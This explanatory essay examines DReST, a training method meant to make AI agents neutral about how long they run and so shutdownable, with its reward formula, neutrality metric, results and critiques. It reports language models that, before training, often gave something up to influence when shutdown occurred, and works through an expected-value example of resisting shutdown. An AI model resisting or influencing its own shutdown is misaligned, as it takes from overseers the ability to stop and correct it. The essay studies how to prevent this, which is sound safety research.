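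Some researchers want to produce even splits deliberately. An AI agent that prefers longer runs has a reason to resist shutdown, so *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would try to do well in whatever time it had, but would have no preference about how long it ran.

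They tested this with simple agents that collect coins in a grid. Each run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent presses a button that delays the end. The agent plays a series of runs in the same grid, and in the i-th run, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. This formula is called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories".

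With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that collects as much as possible earns 1 in the first run. In the second run, it earns 0.95 if it repeats the length and 1.05 if it switches. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't observe its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy gives every length the same probability and collects as much as possible at each length.

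They measure the first of these properties by the entropy of the run lengths in bits, which they call neutrality. With two possible lengths, it reaches its maximum of 1 when both are equally likely. Suppose three routes lead to a short run and one leads to a long run. The table compares a policy that gives each route equal probability with one that gives each length equal probability.

| Policy | Each short route | Long route | Entropy over routes | Neutrality |
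|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over routes | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.81 |
| Even over lengths | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1.79 bits | 1 |

Scoring the entropy of routes would wrongly rank the first policy higher, even though it makes a short run three times as likely as a long one only because more routes lead to it. The DReST reward also depends on lengths rather than routes, so the policy it favours gives each length the same probability, however many routes lead to it. An ordinary entropy bonus on actions would push the agent back towards the first policy.

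The score depends on which runs count as the same length, as it would with any grouping of outcomes. If the short run could last two or three steps, there would be three lengths in total, and a neutral agent would choose the long run only a third of the time.

### What the neutrality scores show

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and a language model. On grids not seen in training, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. The language model scored 0.96 on new prompts. If the agents split their choices the same way on every grid, a score of 0.75 would correspond to probabilities of about 79% and 21%, which is more uneven than the 75% and 25% that comes from counting routes. But the scores are averages, so the agents may have split their choices evenly on some grids and hardly at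 all on others.

The way actions are encoded makes the language model's score harder to interpret. The example prompt lists five actions, labelled (a) to (e). Three press the button, which leads to a long run, and two don't. A model that picked a letter at random would choose a long run 60% of the time and score 0.97, about the same as the trained model. A high neutrality score on such a prompt is therefore not evidence that training worked.

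The trained model differs from a random picker in its usefulness score, which is the average share of the available coins it collects, given the length of the run. On the example prompt, a random picker would collect half of the available coins at either length, for a score of 0.5. The trained model scored 1.0, so it evidently chose the best action at each length while still varying the length, which random picking can't explain.

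### Does randomising show a lack of preference?

Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour: an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose randomly between them. On this definition, an agent that picks X 99% of the time has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues' model would treat the same choices as a strong preference, with the options' mean utilities about 2.3 units apart. The neutrality score is closer to Mazeika and colleagues' view, since a 99 to 1 split scores 0.08.

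The even split also has an obvious cause in training. DReST gives less reward for repeating a length, so someone could describe the agent as preferring variety across the whole series of runs. This doesn't matter for Thornley and colleagues' claims, which are only about behaviour. But it means the even split can't show whether the agent lacks a ranking of run lengths or has learned to ignore one.

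A more telling test is whether the agent would give something up to change how long it runs. Thornley and colleagues expect that it wouldn't, provided it meets some further conditions. When the results of its actions are uncertain, such an agent, which they call neutral, adds up how well each option does at each length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose doing nothing gives a 10% chance of a long run, worth 20, and a 90% chance of a short run, worth 10. Resisting shutdown reverses these chances but lowers the value of either run by 1. An agent that maximised expected value would resist, because resisting has an expected value of 18 and doing nothing has one of 11. A neutral agent would not resist, because 19 + 9 is less than 20 + 10.

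A forum post on the same project as Cullen and colleagues' paper, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a test of this kind, in which language models could influence when shutdown occurred by giving something up. DReST training lowered the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Whether these probabilities count as low depends on which actions were available, because a model picking at random from three actions, one of which influenced shutdown, would do so a third of the time. The post also reports how often influencing shutdown was the model's most likely choice. Before training, this was the case on 59% of prompts for Qwen and 53% for Llama, and afterwards on about 1% and 0%. This is better evidence that training changed how the models ranked the options, though it could miss a preference spread across several less likely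 replies.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that neutral agents show no preference for longer runs, but objects that this greatly reduces their performance, since running for longer is often the better choice. A neutral agent would press the button only half the time, even if pressing it gave access to far more coins.

His example is also an extreme form of the improvement test. An indifferent agent would press the button every time, or nearly every time, once the long run offered enough extra coins. An agent that still splits evenly isn't indifferent in this sense. It also can't simply be ignoring coins if it reliably collects the more valuable ones when the length of the run is fixed.
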